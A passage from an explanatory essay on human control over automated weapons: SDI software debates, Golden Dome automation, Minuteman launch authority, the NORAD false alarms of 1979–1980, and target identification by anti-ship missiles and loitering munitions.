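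In December 1985, the panel that Parnas had left, by then known as the Eastport group, agreed that the tightly centralised designs contractors had proposed would be very hard to program and test. But it thought the software was feasible if designers chose a simpler structure from the start, with many battle stations that worked largely on their own and coordinated loosely. A fault in one station would then do limited damage, and engineers could test a few stations and draw conclusions about the rest. The Los Angeles Times article *Budget Limits 'Star Wars,' Pentagon Says* reports that three leading computer scientists also testified against the view that such a system would be too complex to work.

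Parnas replied that the stations would not be independent. They would need one another's sensor data to tell warheads from decoys, so one station's error could mislead others. Stations that shared no data would avoid this problem, but several might fire at the same missile while other missiles got through. The Eastport design could therefore simplify the software only by making the defence less effective. It also did not answer Parnas's main objection, because tests of individual stations could not reproduce a full-scale attack on all of them.

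In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on scientific questions, reached a view closer to Parnas's. It concluded that doubts about the software's dependability might never be resolved, and that there was a significant probability of catastrophic failure the first time the defence was used in a real war. It based this judgement on experience with other large programs, since there was no SDI software to examine. The United States never built the system, so neither side's prediction was tested.

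Supporters of missile defence also reply that it may deter an attack even if its software is unreliable, because an attacker cannot be sure that it will fail. The argument has some force, but it covers only a failure to stop an attack. If a defence fires when there has been no attack, doubts about its reliability make matters worse.

### Golden Dome and the automation dial

Golden Dome, the missile defence that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, has revived these questions. The system is meant to combine existing weapons such as Patriot with new sensors and possibly with interceptors in orbit. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026) reports that 12 companies won contracts worth $3.2 billion to build prototype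 interceptors, which are to attack missiles in the boost phase and other phases of flight. The companies are to demonstrate by 2028 that the prototypes can work with the rest of the system. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* (2026) reports that Guetlein now treats the orbital layer as optional and would leave it out if industry cannot make it affordable.

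Officials said little at first about who would authorise these interceptors to fire. The Army's Frank Lozano said that planners had to define which decisions algorithms could make and which needed a human (Defense Daily, *Lozano*). At a missile defence conference in August 2025, officials discussed using AI for fire control, the step from tracking a target to shooting at it, but gave no details of what this would mean in practice, Defense One (2025) reported. Dan Wald of Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor later among the 12 prototype winners, proposed moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Later that month Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argued that a mass attack would require command and control that made decisions without human input (Sherman 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

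Serving officials became more specific about human control during 2026. In February Marcia Holmes, Golden Dome's deputy director, told a conference that AI and autonomy would "change how we deploy and use our weapons", according to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026). Guetlein's written statement to a Senate subcommittee in April, *Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities* (2026), covers threats, costs and contracts but not human control of firing. At a missile defence symposium in August, he said operators would be able to choose how much automation to use, "from none to fully automated", and would want more as the fighting sped up. On 14 September he added that in peacetime the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop".

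Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome but object that Guetlein has described a slider without saying who moves it. Somebody must decide that the threat has accelerated, and an enemy might learn what prompts the change. They want the government to write and rehearse the rules before it fields the first interceptor. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, whose radar detections can trigger public warnings within seconds without human involvement. The method is comparable, but the stakes are higher for Golden Dome because a mistaken interception could destroy another country's satellite launch, whereas a mistaken warning sends people to shelters.

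A more basic difficulty is that a surprise attack would begin in peacetime, with the dial still on manual. With some 40 seconds for a boost-phase decision, the attacking missiles could burn out before anyone changed the setting. Unless the orbital interceptors run automatically whenever an attack is possible, a surprise attack would probably get past them and later layers would have to deal with it. Ground-based interceptors attack later in the flight, so they have more time and could stay under direct human control for longer. The degree of automation may therefore need to differ from layer to layer, but Guetlein's public remarks describe a single range of settings.

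Parnas's doubts about testing also apply to Golden Dome. Since 1985, Patriot and several other parts of the system have fired in combat, so engineers have been able to find and repair faults in the way he thought essential, but the combined system has not been used in combat. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large-scale tests concentrated on software and new links between sensors and weapons. Such tests can show that the links work, but they cannot reproduce a mass attack by an enemy who is trying to break them.

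Guetlein's two descriptions of the design echo the dispute between Parnas and the Eastport group. In his April statement, he said the components can all operate independently, so that engineers can replace one without rebuilding the rest. In August, Defense Daily quoted him as saying that Patriot, the naval defences and the others needed to be "one system" with no seams between them. Independent components are easier to test and to supervise separately. A single system can choose the best weapon for each threat, but an operator who wants to question that choice must understand data from all the component systems in the few seconds before the interceptor must launch.

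## Nuclear missiles: launch authority and the false warnings of 1979 and 1980

Minuteman is a long-range nuclear missile that the US Air Force has kept in underground silos since the early 1960s. Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, but nobody can recall, redirect or destroy a Minuteman after launch because it cannot receive commands.

Minuteman steers by inertial guidance, which measures the missile's own motion. Gyroscopes keep a small platform inside the missile steady, and accelerometers on the platform measure how hard the engines are pushing and in which direction. A computer adds up the accelerations to find the missile's velocity, adds up the velocities to find its position, and corrects any departure from the planned path. When the velocity is right for the target, the missile releases its warhead, which coasts the rest of the way. At intercontinental range, an error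 of one metre per second in the final speed shifts the impact point by kilometres, so no person could steer the missile by hand. Because the guidance system receives no outside signals, an enemy cannot jam it, but no one can call the missile back after launch either.

### From the president's order to the launch

Only the president can authorise a nuclear launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) explains that the president may consult military advisers but does not need their agreement or that of Congress, and that the advisers must then pass on the order. Before giving the order, the president proves their identity with a secret code. The launch crews receive the order as a coded message, which they must authenticate before acting.

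A Minuteman crew is two officers in an underground launch centre. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* describes the procedure for Minuteman II, an earlier model. The officers took two keys from a safe and strapped into their chairs. The commander called out the codes that verified the message and the deputy repeated them. They then turned their keys at the same moment. The keyholes were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both keys at once.

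Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missile force, says the crew of a Minuteman III launch centre first enable the missile with a code and then cast a "launch vote". A launch also requires a second vote, from another launch centre or an airborne command post. The National Park Service, which preserves a former launch centre in South Dakota, says a crew there would have finished its work in less than five minutes. The missiles would have taken another half hour to reach their targets.

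In 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered locks on American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe. Allied troops worked close to many of these weapons, and a determined group might have seized one. Nobody could set off a locked weapon without a code that higher authorities withheld. In the 1950s, by contrast, air-defence commanders had both nuclear weapons and advance permission to fire them.

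Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that past reforms aimed to stop rogue commanders and mistakes in the silos from causing an unauthorised launch. Those reforms do not protect against a genuine order based on a false warning. Launch crews can check that a message is authentic, but they depend on the people who monitor the warning system to determine whether enemy missiles are really on their way.

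### Seven warning conferences a day

In 1979 the United States watched for a Soviet attack with satellites, which detected the heat of rocket engines soon after launch, and radars, which detected the missiles themselves some minutes later. Because the two relied on different physical effects, officers could check one against the other. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes where the data went.

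The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, analysed data from all the sensors. It sent its results to three other command posts: one in the Pentagon, a reserve centre in Maryland, and that of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and the land-based missiles. All three also received data directly from the satellites and from the newest coastal radars, which watched for missiles from submarines, so their duty officers could compare NORAD's results with data that had not passed through its computers. The northern radars that tracked land-based missiles sent data only to NORAD, so for those missiles the other posts could check NORAD's results only against the satellite data.

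When a sensor picked up anything suspicious, the four posts conferred by telephone. Hart and Goldwater count the conferences at each level:

| Type of conference | Who joined | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior commanders | 2 | 2 |
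| Missile attack | The president and all senior officials | 0 | 0 |

That is about seven conferences a day. Most arose because the satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, and other sources of heat can look like a rocket. Faults in computers and communications equipment also produced false data, by NORAD's estimate two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of these incidents before June 1980.

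One of the four threat assessment conferences took place on 3 October 1979, after a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. A memo by William Odom, the White House military assistant, in the National Security Archive (1979) collection says that the Pentagon duty officer should technically have brought in the defence secretary and the national security adviser. The officer did not do so because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

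### A test scenario on live screens

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the reserve centre showed a massive Soviet attack, according to MIT analyst Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400. The attack looked realistic because the data came from a test scenario that had entered the live system.

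The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. Air defence commanders put their whole interceptor force on alert, and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president on board. Minuteman launch centres received a preliminary warning.

In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of the incident for President Jimmy Carter. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none. The conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to give its assessment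 that there was no attack.

Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. Kimball (2019), who heads the Arms Control Association, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the military's records. His account is also compatible with Forden's, since a launch crew can receive a warning without changing its alert status.

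The cause of the false alarm is uncertain. Press reports blamed a NORAD employee for loading the wrong tape, but Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the fault, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but its superiors refused for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). After the false alarm, the Air Force set up a separate test centre. The centre cost $16 million, according to the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress.

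### The faulty chip

The false warnings of mid-1980 came from messages that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. Investigators concluded that a failing 46-cent chip in the communications equipment had replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random.

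On 28 May 1980, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the reserve centre's showed 9,000. Nobody raised the alert. At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, the false numbers came back and kept changing. The timeline below combines Hart and Goldwater's account with Brown's report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and a NORAD chronology, the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*:

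| Minutes after the first false display (approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference; 220 land-based missiles then appear, all marked as having already landed |
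| 24 | The Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later |

NORAD's own screen never showed any missiles, because its data arrived by a different route. When SAC called to ask about the attack, NORAD's staff said they had no sign of one, but they had no way to see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

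According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers fit no pattern that an attack would produce, and each post saw different numbers. The incident still lasted more than half an hour. The Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the procedures for such a conference included preparing airborne command posts for take-off, and as a result a command aircraft took off and stayed up for several hours.

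NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false numbers returned. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the reserve centre's showed 2,020. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again, although everyone now knew the system was producing errors. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. NORAD dismissed the warning within about three minutes, but SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first false display.

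The chip may not be the whole explanation, because counts of 9,000 and 6 contain no 2s, and Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. But NORAD removed the conditions that had let a small fault look like an attack by changing the format of the test messages and installing a screen that showed what it was sending out. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

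### Was it judgement or luck?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war in June 1980, because "the human part correctly evaluated" the false information. Brown admitted to Carter that the incidents had weakened his confidence in the computers, but he trusted the "human safeguards". The record partly supports both views. The duty officers doubted the data almost at once, nobody convened a missile attack conference, and SAC's crews did not take off.

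The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* argues that low tension with the Soviet Union made the officers sceptical of the warning in November 1979. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, warns that a false alarm during a crisis or a Soviet missile test could have gone much worse. Such a coincidence was quite possible, because in March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles in an exercise, and one appeared for a time to be on a course that might reach the United States. If the false numbers had appeared during that exercise, the satellites would have detected real launches at the same time.

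Political calm is a weaker explanation for why officers dismissed the warnings of June 1980, because relations with the Soviet Union were poor six months after it invaded Afghanistan. The jumbled numbers did make those warnings easier to dismiss than the one in November 1979. No American crew in these incidents faced the hardest combination, a realistic false warning of an attack during a crisis.

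A rough calculation can compare the influence of politics with that of the sensors. False warnings of a mass attack appeared three times in the 18 months that Hart and Goldwater cover, on 9 November 1979 and on 3 and 6 June 1980, or about once every 182 days. This count excludes the six-second display of 28 May 1980, which raised no alert. The other figures in this calculation are assumptions.

- In calm times, suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000. A screen full of missiles then has about a 2 percent chance of being true.
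- In a crisis, suppose the daily chance is 1 in 100. The same screen has about a 65 percent chance of being true.
- Now suppose that the satellites and radars would both miss a mass attack only once in 1,000 times. If they show nothing, the chance in a crisis falls to about 0.2 percent.
- If officers suspect that the enemy has disabled the sensors, and think they would miss one attack in ten, the chance is about 15 percent.

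Political tension strongly affects how people interpret a warning, but a trustworthy second source can outweigh it. Brown was therefore largely right about 1979 and 1980, though the officers judged well because they had evidence that had not passed through the faulty equipment and time to examine it. The November assessment took about six minutes, and Odom had counted only four or five minutes remaining in the October case. The GAO testified to Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

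Officials further from the sensors were less able to judge whether a warning was real. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, recounts that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack. In a second call, Odom put it at 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Kimball dates the incident to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better than the date of 9 November 1979 in the National Security Archive's 2012 history, because the November alarm came at about nine in the morning. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, so the details may be unreliable. If the story is broadly right, Brzezinski was ready to recommend a nuclear strike after the duty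 officers had stopped believing the warning.

The Soviet Union might also have reacted to American precautions. Starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse, but an opponent who detects it may not know that it is a precaution. After the November alarm the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In June 1980 reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their warning systems and respond with an alert of their own. An official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

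### Rules on AI and nuclear launch

The government has since ruled out handing the launch decision to AI. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first such statement, but it was not a treaty and provided no way to check compliance.

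Congress followed in December 2024 with section 1638 of the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2025. Under this section, according to the encyclopaedia article *Nuclear command and control*, AI must not undermine nuclear safeguards, the authentication of orders, or the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decisions.

Congress is considering a stricter rule. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence law for fiscal year 2027, which includes broader rules on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft does not include a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a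 separate bill eight days earlier. At that stage the draft was only a committee's recommendation to the Senate.

The Senate clause covers the decision to launch, but the errors of 1979 and 1980 were in the information that would be used to make that decision. The 2022 policy also covers "informing" the president, but an officer might satisfy its wording by approving a computer's assessment without being able to check it. This matters because the Pentagon is replacing much of its nuclear command network, which by some estimates has 250 separate systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). If new software combined satellite and radar data into a single assessment before anyone saw them, there could still be a human in the loop at every step, but officers would no longer have the separate displays that exposed the false attacks.

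## Homing missiles that find their own target: the Tomahawk anti-ship missile and its successors

A Minuteman missile can fly to a fixed point on the map because silos and cities don't move. A ship may move tens of kilometres before a missile arrives, so a long-range anti-ship missile has to find it again. In the 1980s the US Navy carried an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile, a small pilotless jet with a warhead. It searched for its target at the end of the flight and had no radio link through which anyone could call it off.

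### What the person authorises

The land-attack Tomahawk is an example of guidance to a fixed point. Planners set its whole route in advance, including each turn, climb and dive. Hatch, Luber and Walker (1992), in *Fifty Years of Strike Warfare Research at the Applied Physics Laboratory*, write that it "will only do what it is preprogrammed to do". The person who fires it authorises an attack on a place, and the missile hits whatever is there when it arrives. (A later section covers the land-attack Tomahawks at Minab, Iran, in 2026.)

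The missile can also miscalculate its position. The original version measured the rise and fall of the ground with a radar altimeter and matched it to stored maps. In trials that began in 1973, an aircraft carried the guidance system over one stretch of New England 15 times, and the system calculated the wrong position seven times. The contractor had estimated the chance of failure at four in a million, using general statistics such as terrain roughness. William Spohn, an analyst at the laboratory, had simulated flights along many paths across the map and estimated about 50 percent, because some stretches of ground resembled others. Current versions also use GPS, and commanders can redirect them in flight by satellite, according to NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation procurement command.

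A person who fires a weapon that locks on before launch authorises an attack on one object already in view. A fighter pilot with an early heat-seeking Sidewinder missile chose an aircraft, waited for the missile's sensor to detect its heat, and fired. The missile could still turn towards a different source of heat, but it started out tracking the aircraft the pilot had chosen.

A weapon that searches after launch has not yet detected a target when it is fired. The person authorising the launch may have a particular ship in mind, but in practice approves an attack on any object in a certain area that the sensor matches to a description. How closely this fits the person's intention depends on the size of the area, what else is in it and how well the sensor can tell objects apart.

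American forces used both kinds of homing in the Second World War. The Bat, a glide bomb of 1945, carried a radar. An operator in the aircraft picked out a ship's echo on a screen and released the bomb once its radar had locked on. The Mark 24 torpedo, nicknamed Fido, first saw combat in May 1943, according to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) by Robert Work, deputy defence secretary from 2014 to 2017. An aircraft dropped Fido where a German submarine had just dived. The torpedo circled, listened through underwater microphones around its body and steered towards the submarine's noise.

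Fido's crude sensor could not tell a German submarine from an Allied one, but its short search made up for this. It ran at 12 knots for about ten minutes, so it could travel less than 4 km, and the aircrew had usually seen the target moments before.

### A search area the size of Luxembourg

The Navy's Harpoon missile, in service since 1977, flies low along a preset course, switches on its radar near the target and locks on to a ship. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, used a very similar radar but flew much further. CSIS's *Tomahawk*, a reference page from a Washington research institute, gives its range as 460 km.

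At 880 km/h, the missile took about 31 minutes to fly that far. A ship making 30 knots, or 55.6 km/h, covers 29 km in the same time. If nobody knew which way the ship would turn, it could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 29 km, an area of about 2,600 square km, or roughly the size of Luxembourg.

That figure assumes the Navy knew exactly where the target ship was at launch. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a blog history that draws on the naval analyst Norman Friedman, says the delay between a sighting and its arrival on the firing ship fell from several hours in the early 1970s to usually less than an hour. The search area grows with the square of the time since the sighting, so even a modest delay mattered more than the missile's flight time. The table assumes both missiles fly at 880 km/h and the target moves at 30 knots. Harpoon's range, about 60 nautical miles (111 km),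 comes from GAO's *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981).

| Missile and age of the sighting at launch | Total time since sighting | Distance the ship can move | Area to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpoon, new sighting | 8 minutes | 7 km | 150 square km |
| Tomahawk, new sighting | 31 minutes | 29 km | 2,600 square km |
| Tomahawk, 30 minutes old | 61 minutes | 57 km | 10,100 square km |
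| Tomahawk, one hour old | 91 minutes | 85 km | 22,500 square km |

These are worst cases. If the crew also knew the ship's course and speed, they could aim the missile at its expected position and search a smaller area. An attack worked roughly as follows:

1. Computers combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and radio direction finders into a picture of the shipping in the area. Between reports, they estimated each ship's position from its last known course and speed.
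2. A commander chose an enemy ship. The weapon control system on the firing ship selected a search pattern and calculated the probability of success.
3. The missile flew towards the expected position. Some distance short of it, according to the online missile directory entry *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, it began to weave from side to side. One receiver picked up radar signals from ships while the missile's own radar searched for echoes.
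4. When the radar locked on to a ship, the missile dropped close to the sea and attacked.

The search also took time. If the radar covered a strip 20 km wide, the missile had to fly 130 km to search 2,600 square km. That took about nine minutes, during which the target could move another 8 km. Naval Gazing says that the fuel needed for the search pattern cut the missile's useful range from about 450 nautical miles to 250.

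A radar echo gives a ship's position and some idea of its size, but little indication of whose it is. The receiver could help identify the ship by detecting signals from a type of radar that only certain warships carried, but only if the target's radar was on.

Unlike Safeguard's crews, the commander had plenty of time to decide before launch, but relied on information that was already out of date. After launch nobody monitored the missile. *C2T of the Antiship Tomahawk Missile*, an article signed W.J.R. and written for The Submarine Review when the weapon was new, argues that a submarine captain should not normally control such attacks. The captain might hit the wrong ship 200 miles away, with political consequences, and a submarine trying to stay hidden could not easily receive all the information needed to avoid this. W.J.R. wanted a headquarters on shore to choose the targets. He also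 wanted crews to estimate the target's course from several sightings, because a missile circling with its radar on would lose surprise and be easier to shoot down.

### Seventeen hits from 139 missiles

The Navy tested its targeting network in exercises called Outlaw Shark, which Werrell (1985), in *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*, dates from January 1977. A ground station in Naples, a surface ship and a submarine took part in simulated launches in the Mediterranean. Hatch and his co-authors, whose laboratory helped to run the exercises, write that the exercises showed the targeting was feasible. But GAO reported that the Navy's own evaluation of tests and fleet exercises in 1978 had found its ability to detect, classify and target distant ships "seriously limited", and that identification was especially weak. GAO also criticised later tests because they lacked specific criteria for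 success and took place in a structured environment that an enemy would not provide.

Naval Gazing reports that in one simulation in the 1980s, 17 of 139 missiles hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships and 8 hit neutral ships, which leaves 61 that hit nothing. The Navy wanted 90 percent to hit the intended ship, but only 12 percent did. About one in ten of the missiles that hit a ship hit a neutral one. A single simulation is weak evidence, since the result depends heavily on how many ships its designers put in the area and where they put them.

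Whether these results were acceptable depended on the war. In a battle against the Soviet fleet in the open ocean, a missile that hit some enemy warship half the time would have been useful, and Naval Gazing suggests that the constant threat of attack would have disrupted Soviet operations. In a crowded gulf during a limited conflict, eight neutral ships would probably have been unacceptable. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes the missile's short career to the difficulty of identifying and targeting ships at such distances. The end of the Cold War also removed the setting in which its errors mattered least. The Navy never fired the missile in combat. It took the last ones off its warships in 1994, according to CSIS, and converted them for use against land targets.

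The targeting network was more successful than the missile. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Navy and its allies used the network to direct ships and aircraft to suspicious vessels during the blockade of Iraq. A mistaken identification there led to an unnecessary inspection, because a boarding party looked at the ship before anyone used force.

### LRASM and the library of ships

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) is meant to identify its target better. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, launched the first prototype on 27 August 2013 (DARPA 2013). The missile is stealthy and related to an Air Force weapon for land targets. Its designers wanted it to depend less on surveillance aircraft, radio links and GPS, which an enemy might destroy or jam.

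The crew give LRASM the target's approximate location. A radio-frequency sensor then helps locate the ship, and an infrared camera helps identify it at closer range. Army Recognition, a trade site, says the missile can pick out specific targets within a group of ships. The missile carries a "threat target library", according to the Pentagon test office report quoted in TWZ's *Land Attack Capability Axed On AGM-158C LRASM Anti-Ship Missile*. Work explains that weapons with such libraries generally use software to compare a possible target's features with those of approved targets, and do not attack if they find no match.

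The risk of choosing the wrong ship depends on the number of ships in the search area as well as on how well the missile recognizes its target. In a made-up example, the area holds the target and 20 other ships, and the software has a 2 percent chance of mistaking each of the others for the target. If the missile comes across the ships in random order, it will pass an average of ten others before reaching the target. The chance of a false match among those ten is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. If a more accurate initial location leaves only two other ships in the area, the missile will pass an average of one, and the chance falls to about 2 percent. The public sources give no real error rate for LRASM.

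DARPA called the missile "autonomous" in 2013, but a later DARPA page calls it "semi-autonomous". NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)* refers to "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms" that can find specific targets from imprecise information. The argument for "semi-autonomous" is that a person selects the enemy ship before launch, and the software only finds it again. Pentagon policy also lets the operator select a "specific target group", a phrase that a later section examines.

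Critics reply that the operator supplies a description and a rough location, and software decides which object at sea fits them. Nobody checks that decision before the missile hits. Work records a similar objection to weapons that choose among the vehicles in a group, but rejects it because a person has approved an attack on the whole group.

Work's examples make it harder to defend the official description of LRASM as "semi-autonomous". He classes the Tomahawk anti-ship missile as autonomous, although its crews also fired it at a particular enemy ship. Crews do much the same thing with both missiles, so the difference must lie in how reliably each missile finds the ship they chose. If LRASM nearly always finds that ship, "semi-autonomous" is a fair description. If it often confuses similar ships, it has the same problem as the Tomahawk despite the different label. If a crew told it to attack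 any warship in its library within a given area, it would be autonomous by any reading.

The question is becoming more important as the Navy and Air Force acquire more of these missiles. Dimitratos (2026), writing for the Greek defence site Onalert, reports that the Navy has received its 500th. Newdick (2026) reports in *B-52 To Get Stealthy AGM-158C Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles* that the Air Force is adding LRASM to the B-52, so all three of its bomber types will carry it. The Navy is also returning to the anti-ship Tomahawk, with a new seeker for moving ships.

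Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (2025) describes a new version of LRASM, the C-3, with a range of about 1,000 miles and AI to distinguish targets and track moving ones. At the Tomahawk's speed, that flight would take 1 hour and 50 minutes. A 30-knot ship could by then be anywhere in some 32,000 square km, an area larger than Belgium. A longer range therefore makes the missile more dependent on outside help, which its designers hoped to do without. The C-3 can exchange data with military satellites, which could keep the search area small unless the enemy jams the link.

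### When the radio link fails

Loitering munitions raise the same issue over shorter distances. These small drones carry a warhead and can circle over an area until they, or an operator watching their video, find a target. Enemies try to jam the video and control signals, so manufacturers have added software that can finish the attack without an operator.

AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 is an American example. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), earlier versions could keep pursuing a target the operator had selected even after losing the data link. Operators otherwise flew the munition themselves until the final dive. Ukraine used a similar technique in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected groups of targets on their screens, and if the signal failed, the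 drones could use computer vision to adjust their course and prioritise targets.

An operator who selects a vehicle on live video knows far more about it than a Tomahawk crew knew about a ship over the horizon. If a munition flying at 30 metres per second loses its link 3 km from the target, it has 100 seconds left to fly. It then resembles the Bat, whose operator also chose the target before losing control of the weapon. But a truck moving at 50 km/h can cover 1.4 km in that time. If it passes behind a building, the software may lose it and lock on to a different truck. Without the link, the operator cannot see this happen, or call off the attack if a bus stops alongside.

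If more time passes between the sighting and the weapon's arrival, the weapon has to search for its target instead of pursuing it. A Just Security article gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 40 km/h, each could be up to 13 km away, somewhere in an area of about 560 square km. The commander approved an attack on that formation, but the drones would now be searching for anything that resembles one of its tanks, possibly among civilians.

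After the Gulf War of 1991, Pentagon engineers developed a small munition called LOCAAS to hunt for mobile missile launchers. It could search 62 square miles (160 square km) and attack anything that matched its library of targets. Work says tests were successful, but the department's leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially as the search grew longer or wider. A data link would have let an operator check the target, but it would have added cost and given the enemy a new weakness to exploit.

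Work nevertheless opposes a general rule that a person must be able to stop a weapon at every step. One American bomb releases 40 submunitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds, so supervising them all would take 40 operators. He argues that such a rule could push commanders towards unguided weapons, which might kill more civilians. His argument is strongest for brief attacks on targets that a person has just identified, and weaker for long searches, when the situation has time to change and someone has time to notice.

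The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* (2025) goes further and calls fully autonomous weapons necessary for defending Taiwan, because communications there may be impossible. Russia may already have such a weapon. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, a loitering munition Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. These reports come from Russia's wartime enemy, and even if the V2U can choose its own targets, Russian forces may not let it do so.

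The American company Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission without help, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still approve each attack. An operator cannot do so through a jammed link, so before launching into an area where jamming is likely, a commander has to decide whether a drone that loses contact should attack, wait or abandon the mission.

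## Aegis and the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

Aegis is the combat system that US Navy cruisers have carried since 1983, and destroyers since the early 1990s. An Aegis ship usually has a live radar track of every aircraft nearby, whereas the crew that fired an anti-ship Tomahawk had no current information about its search area by the time the missile arrived. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's radar had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them.

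### Tracks, rules and the firing key

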